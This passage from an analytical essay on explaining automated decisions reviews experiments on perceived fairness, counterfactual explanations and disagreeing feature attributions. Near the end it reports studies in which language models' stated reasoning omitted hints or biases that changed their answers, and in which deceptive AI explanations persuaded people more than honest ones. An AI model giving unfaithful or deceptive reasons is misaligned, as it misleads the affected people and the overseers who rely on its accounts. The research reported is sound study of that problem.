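| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| General criteria and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| General criteria and the cause of the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The table compares each version with a letter that gave no reasons, averaging over the three requests. Individual reasons clearly helped most. People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones whatever the letter contained, but individual reasons reduced the gap from about 0.5 points to about 0.2. Whether the individual sentence gave a cause or a counterfactual made no significant difference overall.

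Citing "applicable regulations" gives the applicant no information about the decision, since an authority has to follow the regulations anyway. Yet it produced about a quarter of the gain from giving the actual cause when the decision was automated, and nearly half when a human decided. When an official decided on university admission, citing the regulations did about as well as giving individual reasons.

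### When an explanation should make a decision seem less fair

Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) propose in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?* that explanations should raise perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair. If the system discriminates, a good explanation should reveal this and make people think worse of the system. They object to the common assumption that a good explanation makes people think better of a system.

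Suppose people rate a fair lender and a discriminatory one 4 out of 7 when neither gives reasons. One style of explanation raises both ratings to 5. Another raises the fair lender's to 5 and lowers the discriminatory lender's to 3. The second style is better because it helps people tell the lenders apart. But an experiment that reported only the average of the two ratings would show a one-point gain for the first style and none for the second.

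Schoeffer and Kuehl propose an experiment to test for this but report no results. Researchers would train one lending model to approve men and women at equal rates and another to decide mostly by gender, then show each participant explanations from only one of them. Schoeffer and Kuehl note that an explanation based on a similar past applicant would be the same for both models, so that type of explanation could not help anyone detect the discrimination.

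Henning and Langenbach could not answer this question, because they wrote the letters themselves, with no actual system behind them. Their participants may have been right to think better of an authority that gave a specific reason, since a person can at least challenge such a reason. The empty phrase gives the person nothing specific to challenge, and even an authority that ignored its own regulations could print it.

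Schoeffer and Kuehl's rule concerns whole systems, so it needs an addition for people like Ana. Even a fair formula would refuse her because of the false entry. A good explanation might improve her opinion of the formula but worsen her opinion of the refusal. A questionnaire that asked only whether the lender had treated her fairly might not show both changes.

### What people do next

Langer and Valera come closer to studying action in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*. They asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a loan to buy a house. One bank gave no reason. Two named a factor, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The last two advised the applicant that 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan would improve the chances of approval next time.

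On a five-point scale, participants rated the fairness of the refusal without reasons at 2.1 on average. Refusals that named a factor averaged 3.0 and refusals with advice averaged 3.3, so most of the improvement came from receiving any reason at all. Adding advice had a larger effect on whether people thought they could act on the letter, raising that rating from 3.1 to 3.7. The advice also told them more about how the system worked, so Langer and Valera cannot be sure that people liked it because it was actionable.

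Participants found the advice to borrow a smaller amount easier to act on than the advice to earn more, but it made the bank less attractive to them. The researchers suggest that participants imagined having a reason to need the whole amount. They also warn that people may react especially badly if they follow a bank's advice and are still rejected. Following the advice in the letters would only improve the chance of approval, whereas the counterfactuals in Ben's case give an income at which the formula would definitely approve him.

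None of the participants had to follow the advice, so the experiment measured whether an explanation seemed actionable, not whether anyone acted on it. The people who tried GAM Coach were also planning for imaginary loans. What people want from an explanation may not predict how it affects their behaviour. Binns and colleagues mention a study of news recommendations in which readers wanted explanations, but getting them did not lead readers to open more articles.

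Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. All of them could log in to the website of their lender, Sallie Mae, to see their FICO score, a widely used credit score, and two main factors behind it. Some were also notified by email that the score was available, every quarter according to NBER's *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019). Borrowers who received these emails made significantly fewer late payments, and their credit scores rose.

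This trial gives much stronger evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire, but it doesn't show how people respond when a refusal is explained, because the borrowers already had their loans and had not just been turned down. The trial also tested the whole emails rather than the explanation alone, so the effect might have come from the score, the two factors or a periodic reminder to think about debt.

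Reminders alone can help some borrowers. In *Nudging Credit Scores in the Field*, Bracha and Meier report a 2015 experiment with Americans on low to moderate incomes. Among people who started with low credit scores, text-message reminders improved scores, reduced debts and made payments more reliable. Scores did not improve among people who started with middling or high scores. A reminder might therefore be more useful to Carla, who missed a payment and expects no raise, than another account of why the lender refused her, but it would not help Ana, who already pays on time.

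There is little evidence on what refused people do with an explanation. Records of appeals against refused insurance or benefit claims could measure this more directly, because they show whether people acted and whether the decision changed. However, the success rate of appeals is easy to misread.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If its letters give no reasons, 10 people appeal and 8 win, a success rate of 80%. If its letters give reasons, 100 people appeal and 60 win. The success rate is lower, at 60%, but the insurer corrects 52 more mistakes. A high success rate may mean that only people with obvious cases or expert help appeal. To measure the effect of giving reasons, a researcher would have to choose at random which people receive them, then count both the appeals and the corrected decisions.

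### Explanations shown to the human who decides

An explanation might also change a decision before the affected person hears about it. A doctor who can see why an AI recommends surgery might notice that it relied on an outdated scan, and a loan officer might notice that a score depends on something irrelevant.

Adding an explanation to AI advice improves people's performance only slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People with AI advice and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, which would move an average person to about the 70th percentile of those working alone. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, people with both performed only 0.09 standard deviations better than people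 with AI advice alone. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Even this may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the experiments with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, and counterfactual explanations had an effect of almost exactly zero. The differences between types of explanation were not significant, so Haag's results do not show that attributions are better. The results also cover only accuracy, not time, confidence or what people learned for later decisions.

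Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results that seem more favourable to explanation. In an automated review of 420 papers on generative AI, they found that people using AI did better than people working alone, and by more when the AI explained itself. But they call this part of the analysis exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or systems, so Haag's comparison is better evidence of what the explanation itself adds.

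Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together usually did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Human review can therefore make decisions less accurate, and an explanation may not prevent this. Explanations may still lead people to trust the system more, since Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate correlation between explainability and trust. If an explanation increases a doctor's trust without improving her judgment, she may be more willing to follow bad advice.

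Explanations might improve fairness as well as accuracy. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) studied whether warnings about an AI's bias make people's own decisions fairer in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise whether to grant parole (early release from prison) to candidates based on real criminal records. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to black and white, male and female candidates, so no group had a worse record than another.

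Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which group. The researchers simulated the AI. Its recommendations were right half the time, and a random number generator supplied the figures in the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average difference between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without help to 17 with the recommendation alone and 11 with both. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

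A simpler explanation is that participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition: eight alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each person's racial gap regardless of its direction, and chance produces bigger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone without any bias who has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate would have an average gap of about 27 points after judging four black and four white candidates, about 19 after eight from each group, and about 14 after 16 from each. The gaps in the study were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant distortion from the unequal numbers, but this calculation is a good reason to doubt that the charts reduced bias.

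They also report that the average share of correct parole refusals rose from 45% without help to 63% with the chart. The 45% figure is odd because half the candidates had reoffended, so participants with 60% overall accuracy must have been right in more than half of their combined refusals. The average may have been low because some participants refused very few candidates, which makes their individual percentages unreliable. However, participants rated the tool as harder to use with the charts.

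Even a perfect explanation to the loan officer would not solve Ana's problem, because it would give the officer no reason to doubt the false entry. Haag's analysis measured how accurately people classified cases, not what happens when an affected person supplies a fact the decider lacks. The small effects it found are therefore weak evidence against explaining decisions to applicants.

### What affected people ask

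Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people about an employment algorithm or a health wristband, and the interviewees asked about much more than the reasons for a result. Some of their questions were about things that had effects in the experiments. Several wanted to know how the algorithm would treat their own case, and Henning and Langenbach found that individual reasons raised perceived fairness most. Others asked how someone could correct a result, and Yurrita Semperena and colleagues found that having a way to contest a decision improved people's opinion of the procedure.

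The match is weaker for other questions. Participants asked who was responsible for the system, but the loan experiment found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. Oversight is not quite the same as responsibility, though. An applicant who is told that an employee monitors the system may still want the name of someone who can reverse the decision. Participants also asked many technical questions, and the closest match in the German letters was the list of general criteria, which had a fairly small effect.

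People who saw high risks in a system wanted to know why anyone had decided to use it. None of the experiments on perceived fairness tested an answer to that question. Langer and Valera's letters all gave the same reason, that the bank used AI to process applications faster and more precisely, so its effect is unknown. A refused applicant might learn more from being told that the lender had adopted the system to reject risky borrowers or to employ fewer loan officers.

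The answers people received in the interviews made them more confident about their vote on the system. But they sometimes struggled to find the information they needed or to judge how well they understood it, and some tried to have someone else understand it for them. Confidence is therefore no better than perceived fairness as a sign that an explanation has worked. A better test would be to ask a refused applicant what the lender counted against her and what she could do about it.

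### Which letter each standard would support

Under the professional-practice standard, lenders would choose among these letters according to custom, and the experiments show why that is risky. A vague reference to regulations takes a lender no effort, gives an applicant nothing to dispute, and makes a refusal seem somewhat fairer. Advice to earn more makes a bank more attractive than advice to borrow less, even though people find the second easier to follow. If lenders learned which letters produced the most satisfied customers, those letters might become customary without helping applicants get better decisions.

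If the reasonable-person standard is read empirically, the German experiment supports giving people individual reasons, and the loan experiment supports telling them how to contest a refusal. But a court that treated every rise in perceived fairness as proof that information is material would have to count a reference to the "applicable regulations" as material too. The court can avoid this by asking whether the information bears on the choices a person still has after a refusal, because a reference to the regulations would not help Ana with any of them.

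Langer and Valera's results also give some support to the particular-person standard. Advice to borrow less may suit someone who can buy a cheaper house but annoy someone who cannot, so Langer and Valera suggest letting applicants tell the system what they can change. But they did not test this, and their averages do not show how many applicants would have preferred each kind of advice. The case for tailoring explanations after a refusal still depends more on the differences between people like Ana, Ben and Carla than on evidence that tailored letters get more applicants approved.

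People who think individual explanation is the wrong thing to demand can cite Haag's results. Showing explanations to human deciders is a weak safeguard, so an organisation cannot use it as a substitute for testing how often those people decide correctly. If an opaque system gave substantially better advice than an explainable one, the small average benefit of explaining recommendations to doctors would probably not make up the difference. The doctor treating the man with prostate cancer should therefore not assume that he is safer because her system gives reasons. She needs to know how well doctors who use it treat patients like him.

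## Whether the explanation can be true

All three standards from consent law assume that the decision-maker knows the relevant facts and only has to choose which to disclose. A surgeon who warns a patient about a 1% risk of paralysis, for example, can look the figure up. But a lender or doctor who uses AI may not know why the system produced its result, and may rely on a second program to explain the first.

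System-level information is easier to verify than an explanation of a single decision, because a developer can measure accuracy by running the system on past cases with known outcomes. An independent auditor can repeat the test without understanding how the system works. According to Huang and Grote, the result is reliable if the test includes enough cases and the people in it resemble those the system will judge later. A loan formula tested before a recession may be less accurate during one.

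### How to compute a counterfactual

The standard method for generating counterfactual explanations comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, without anyone having to describe the inside of the model. Developers usually train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's internal weights until its outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues instead hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data until the output changes. Their program looks for the altered data that make this sum as small as possible:

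λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's recorded data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the score the model f gives that version, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the program has changed the data, and λ sets the penalty for missing the target. The program finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to y′.

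For the loan applicant, x is an income of 40,000, three years in the job and one missed payment, and y′ is 550. Her real data miss the target by 40 points, so the first term is 1,600 × λ and the distance is zero. Several altered versions reach 550, which makes the first term zero, so the choice among them depends only on how the lender measures distance.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. Suppose the lender's applicants typically vary by 10,000 in income and by two years in the job. Earning 13,334 more then counts as a distance of about 1.33 and four more years as 2, so the lender tells her about her income. If its applicants varied by 5,000 and four years instead, the distances would be about 2.67 and 1, and the lender would tell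 her about her time in the job, even though her data and the scoring formula were the same.

If more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero. The program divides by this deviation, so a programmer has to replace the zero with another number to stop the software from crashing. With the first set of applicants, any number above about 0.75 would make the missed payment the nearest change, and any number below it would leave income the nearest. Whether Ana hears about the false entry on her file could therefore depend on which number the programmer chose.

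Wachter and colleagues present this distance as a first choice that others should refine, and they often prefer to give people several counterfactuals. The choice of measure mattered in their own tests. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they used a cruder measure of distance, the counterfactuals included impossible values, such as a grade average of −1.6.

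With the recommended measure, the method produced sensible statements. According to one, a black student would have had an average predicted grade if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 on the LSAT. The statements for white students mentioned only the LSAT. A white student might conclude that race played no part, although the network used race as an input for everyone. Wachter and colleagues warn that while a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the result depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect.

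### What a counterfactual takes for granted

A counterfactual can be true and still be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four easily overlooked assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and applies the same criticism to the principal reasons in American refusal notices.

One assumption is that each change to an input corresponds to something a person can do. Ben, who expects a promotion, will pass when his income reaches 54,000. If he moved to a new employer to earn that much, his time in the job would drop from three years to zero, he would score only 522, and he would need an income of 63,334 to pass. The lender's statement that 53,334 would have been enough is true only if everything else stays the same, and a letter that mentions only income gives him no reason to think about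 his time in the job.

A counterfactual can also overstate the change a person needs to make. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that lends when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short, so the obvious counterfactual is a salary of $100,000, a 33% raise. But if this person saves 30% of any raise, a raise of about 13%, to $85,000, is enough because it also adds $3,000 to the balance (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

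How much an input varies among applicants doesn't show how hard it would be for one of them to change it, yet the next assumption is that a lender can use this variation alone to put different inputs on one scale. The decision is also connected to the rest of a person's life, though deciders tend to assume it isn't. For example, someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job would be unwise to turn the job down because a lender wanted more time in the old one.

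The last assumption is that the model stays the same, never penalises further improvement and gives only yes-or-no answers. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so Carla could wait four years and face a different formula. Barocas and colleagues note that Wachter's team wants the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model changes. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, and an applicant who waited too long would then be rejected. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan and leave out what would have earned her a cheap one.

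*Algorithmic Recourse* and a later review, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020), trace much of this trouble to a confusion between two questions. A rejected loan applicant can ask which profile would have been approved, or which actions would give her that profile. The lender can answer the first question by running its model on altered data. To answer the second, it needs to know how raises, savings and job changes actually affect one another, and its model does not contain that information.

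### Which mistakes a counterfactual reveals

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it does not have to prove the decision wrong.

Counterfactuals reveal discrimination better than they reveal other errors. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on the counterfactual about race, even if an extra year of experience is a smaller change, because the employer should not have considered his race. A tool built to give practical advice would never mention that counterfactual, since Kenji can't change his race.

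Even a willing employer would have trouble supplying every counterfactual that might matter. A model may reject a black woman who would still have failed as a white woman or as a black man, but would have passed as a white man. Someone therefore has to test combinations of changes as well as single changes. Two characteristics give three sets of changes to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each characteristic can change in only one way.

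Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's system that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a patient named Yaojun. It would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder. People with thalassaemia tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual gives him grounds to object only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

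Plain mistakes in the data are the worst case. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it included that ratio and gave a threshold she already met. Huang and Grote think the bank should simply ask people to confirm that their records are correct.

They also propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm, the jobseeker whose personality tests counted against him, could ask whether a better test result would have got him an interview. Each person could ask only a limited number of questions, because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Caseworkers would help people decide what to ask.

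This proposal would work better for Ana than Huang and Grote's doubts about data errors suggest. She could enter her details as she knows them: 40,000, three years and no missed payments. The formula would approve her, and from that one question she would know that the lender's record was wrong, though not where. If the lender answered only "approved" or "refused", without a score, she would also learn very little about the formula's weights.

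The man with prostate cancer could do something similar with his doctor. If he doubted an old measurement of his tumour, she could enter a new one and see whether the system still recommended surgery. They could do this without understanding the model, but only if they suspected the measurement. Huang and Grote accept that people may not know which of their circumstances matter, that caseworkers are expensive, and that privileged applicants may be better at using the answers to game the system. They leave open how far these drawbacks are tolerable.

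### Why feature attributions disagree

Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual definitively by entering the altered data and seeing whether the result changes. Feature attributions have no equivalent test, and two popular tools for producing them, LIME and SHAP, measure different things. LIME makes many small changes to a person's data and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. SHAP compares the person with a reference group and divides the difference in output among the inputs.

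Suppose the lender adds a rule that subtracts 40 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and a car loan. An applicant with both would regain all 40 points if either were absent, so a method that removes one input at a time attributes 40 points to each, or 80 in total. SHAP, comparing her with people who have neither, attributes 20 to each. Both calculations are correct, and nothing else in the model could settle which one gives the real reason. *GRANITE* (2026) describes such interactions as one of two main sources of disagreement between methods. The other is inputs that tend to go together, such as age and years in a job, because methods differ on whether to credit one with the effect of the other.

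These disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four datasets. The typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the case studies in *XALIGN* (2026), which include German credit data, LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagreed even about whether an input counted for or against a result.

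The same paper that cites Krishna's study reasonably argues that such figures need not cause alarm, because methods that compute different quantities should be expected to give different answers. Their disagreement does not show that any of them has failed. But a refused applicant who reads that her time in the job counted most against her does not know which quantity the lender computed.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that how much this matters depends on what the two sides want. A company that builds a skin cancer detection tool wants doctors to understand the tool's mistakes, so it has reason to pick the most helpful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan expects the customer to use the explanation against it. The bank can choose the method, the settings, the reference group and even the model,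 and each choice can change the stated reason. Since no attribution is uniquely correct, the customer can't show that the bank chose wrongly.

Bordt and colleagues support this with several small experiments. They found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in German credit data with 20 inputs. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another that had made the same decision. They also compared a breast cancer model that was 96% accurate with a model trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The SHAP attributions for the two were hard to tell apart, so an attribution can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing.

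The choice of model can change the reason given for a decision, even when the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares pairs of models across 24 datasets, in cases where both models made the same prediction. In about 35% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed when the models were of the same type, but often disagreed when they were of different types. In the paper's example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one rating is attributed mainly to earlier convictions and the other mainly to age.

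Each of those attributions may be faithful to its own model, since the two models may use the data differently. The result is better evidence that the explanations are arbitrary than that they are false. A court that chose the second model would be holding the defendant's age against him, and he could reasonably ask why it had not chosen a model that relied on his conduct.

Some of the instability may not matter to the person who gets the letter. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting a number, such as an income, into bands instead of using the exact figure. In up to 94% of cases, the SHAP amounts changed a great deal although the prediction stayed the same. But the change was mainly in the amounts, not in which input came first. American refusal notices name factors without amounts, so this kind of change might not affect them.

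### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can explain a decision in fluent sentences, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If adding the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

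In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was the user's opinion and it changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 53.9% of the time across all the models.

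The text that a user would normally see mentioned the hint less often. In a separate count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A refused applicant would probably receive something like the final answer. The percentages depend on what counts as a mention. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, but that is far too small to explain a gap of about 59 points between the reasoning and the answers.

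*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests language models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, which are closer to real cases than exam questions with planted hints. The researchers change one characteristic across many applications and check whether the decisions shift. They count a shift as an unstated bias if the model's reasoning never cites the characteristic. They found such biases in the hiring task. A rejected candidate could therefore get a well-written letter about her experience when something else had tipped the decision.

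Language models are also poor at finding their own counterfactuals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which several models made a prediction and then altered the input to change that prediction. The alterations usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made one too small to change the prediction. In the loan case, this would be like telling the applicant that she needed an income of 150,000, which is true but useless, and then correcting it to 41,000, which would have given her a score of 513.

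Researchers might avoid these problems by looking inside the model instead of trusting what it writes. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The company says such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. Its researchers also report that Claude has an internal workspace holding thoughts that do not appear in its output, so the output may leave out something relevant.

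That is far from something a lender could put in a refusal letter. A tool for detecting dishonest reasoning can be useful even if it misses some cases, but Ana needs the right reason for one decision. The translation itself comes from a trained model, so someone would have to check that it was faithful too.

### False explanations that persuade

An unfaithful explanation can do more harm when people don't recognise it, and deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than honest ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,199 people rated how far they believed news headlines, saw an AI classify each headline as true or false with an explanation, and rated it again. Deceptive explanations changed their ratings more than honest ones did, by an estimated 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.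 The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may persuade for the same reasons that false news spreads, such as novelty and emotion.

A refusal letter leaves less room for new claims, and applicants know more about their own finances than about the subject of a stranger's headline. Ana would notice if the letter gave the wrong income, but she could not tell if it misstated how the lender weighed her income, because she has never seen the formula. The Austrian customer CK had the same difficulty with the credit agency's claim of "equal weighting".

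### Who can check an explanation

Different people can check different parts of an explanation, as the table sets out.

| Kind of information | What the affected person can check | What an examiner who can run the system can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | Very little | Whether the figure holds on new cases | Whether the system is right about this person |
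| Recorded inputs | Whether they are true | Whether the system used these entries | Facts that the record leaves out |
| Counterfactual | Whether she already meets the stated condition | Whether the change alters the result | Whether a more useful one exists, and whether she can act on it |
| Feature attribution | Very little | Whether the decider followed its stated method | Which method gives the real reason |
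| A language model's own account | Factual claims about herself | Whether changing a stated reason alters the result | Whether the account leaves out something that mattered |

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the system should ignore the decider's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, because the examiner can compare thousands of cases and doesn't have to wait for the lender to reveal a problem. Explanations are still useful to the applicant, because an examiner who tests the loan formula has no reason to doubt the missed payment recorded on Ana's file.

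American credit law and the Court of Justice's ruling already require explanations to be true. Making deciders prove that their explanations are true would go further. Deciders have access to the system and the affected person usually does not, so it makes little sense to expect her to show that an explanation is false.

A lender can prove with little work that a counterfactual is true of its model. Before sending a letter, it can run the altered application through the model and keep the inputs, the result and the model version. A regulator can then repeat the calculation later without showing the applicant the formula. It would be unreasonable to require the lender to prove that the counterfactual would work as advice, because the lender cannot know how a new job would change the rest of someone's life. The letter should therefore state which facts the counterfactual assumes stay the same.

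For attributions, a lender can prove only that it did the arithmetic it described. A regulator could still make it harder for the lender to choose convenient reasons by requiring it to fix its method and comparison group in advance and use them for every applicant. The lender might pick a method that suited it overall, but not one to suit a particular dispute. Where the law demands a strong form of explanation, Bordt and colleagues would go further and have deciders use models simple enough to understand directly. The loan formula is one such model. Its weights are the same for everyone, though people could still argue about which comparison to make.

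A language model's own account of a decision should not count as proof of the reasons for it. If a separate formula made the decision, a language model can safely help put the reasons into plain words, as long as the lender checks the letter against the formula. If the language model made the decision, the lender could remove the missed payment from the application and run it again, several times if the answers vary. This could confirm that the missed payment mattered, but it could not rule out other reasons. A lender that has to give the actual reasons for refusals, but cannot establish them, should not let the model refuse applications.

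A doctor has another option, because she is advising a patient who can still refuse. She can truthfully tell him that she does not know why the system recommends surgery, and describe how well its recommendations have turned out for men like him. That may be more useful than a chart of attributions that neither of them can verify.

A duty to prove that an explanation is faithful would help Ana only if the lender also had to show her the data it used, including the missed payment. Otherwise, the lender could meet that duty with a letter that mentioned only the income she needed.
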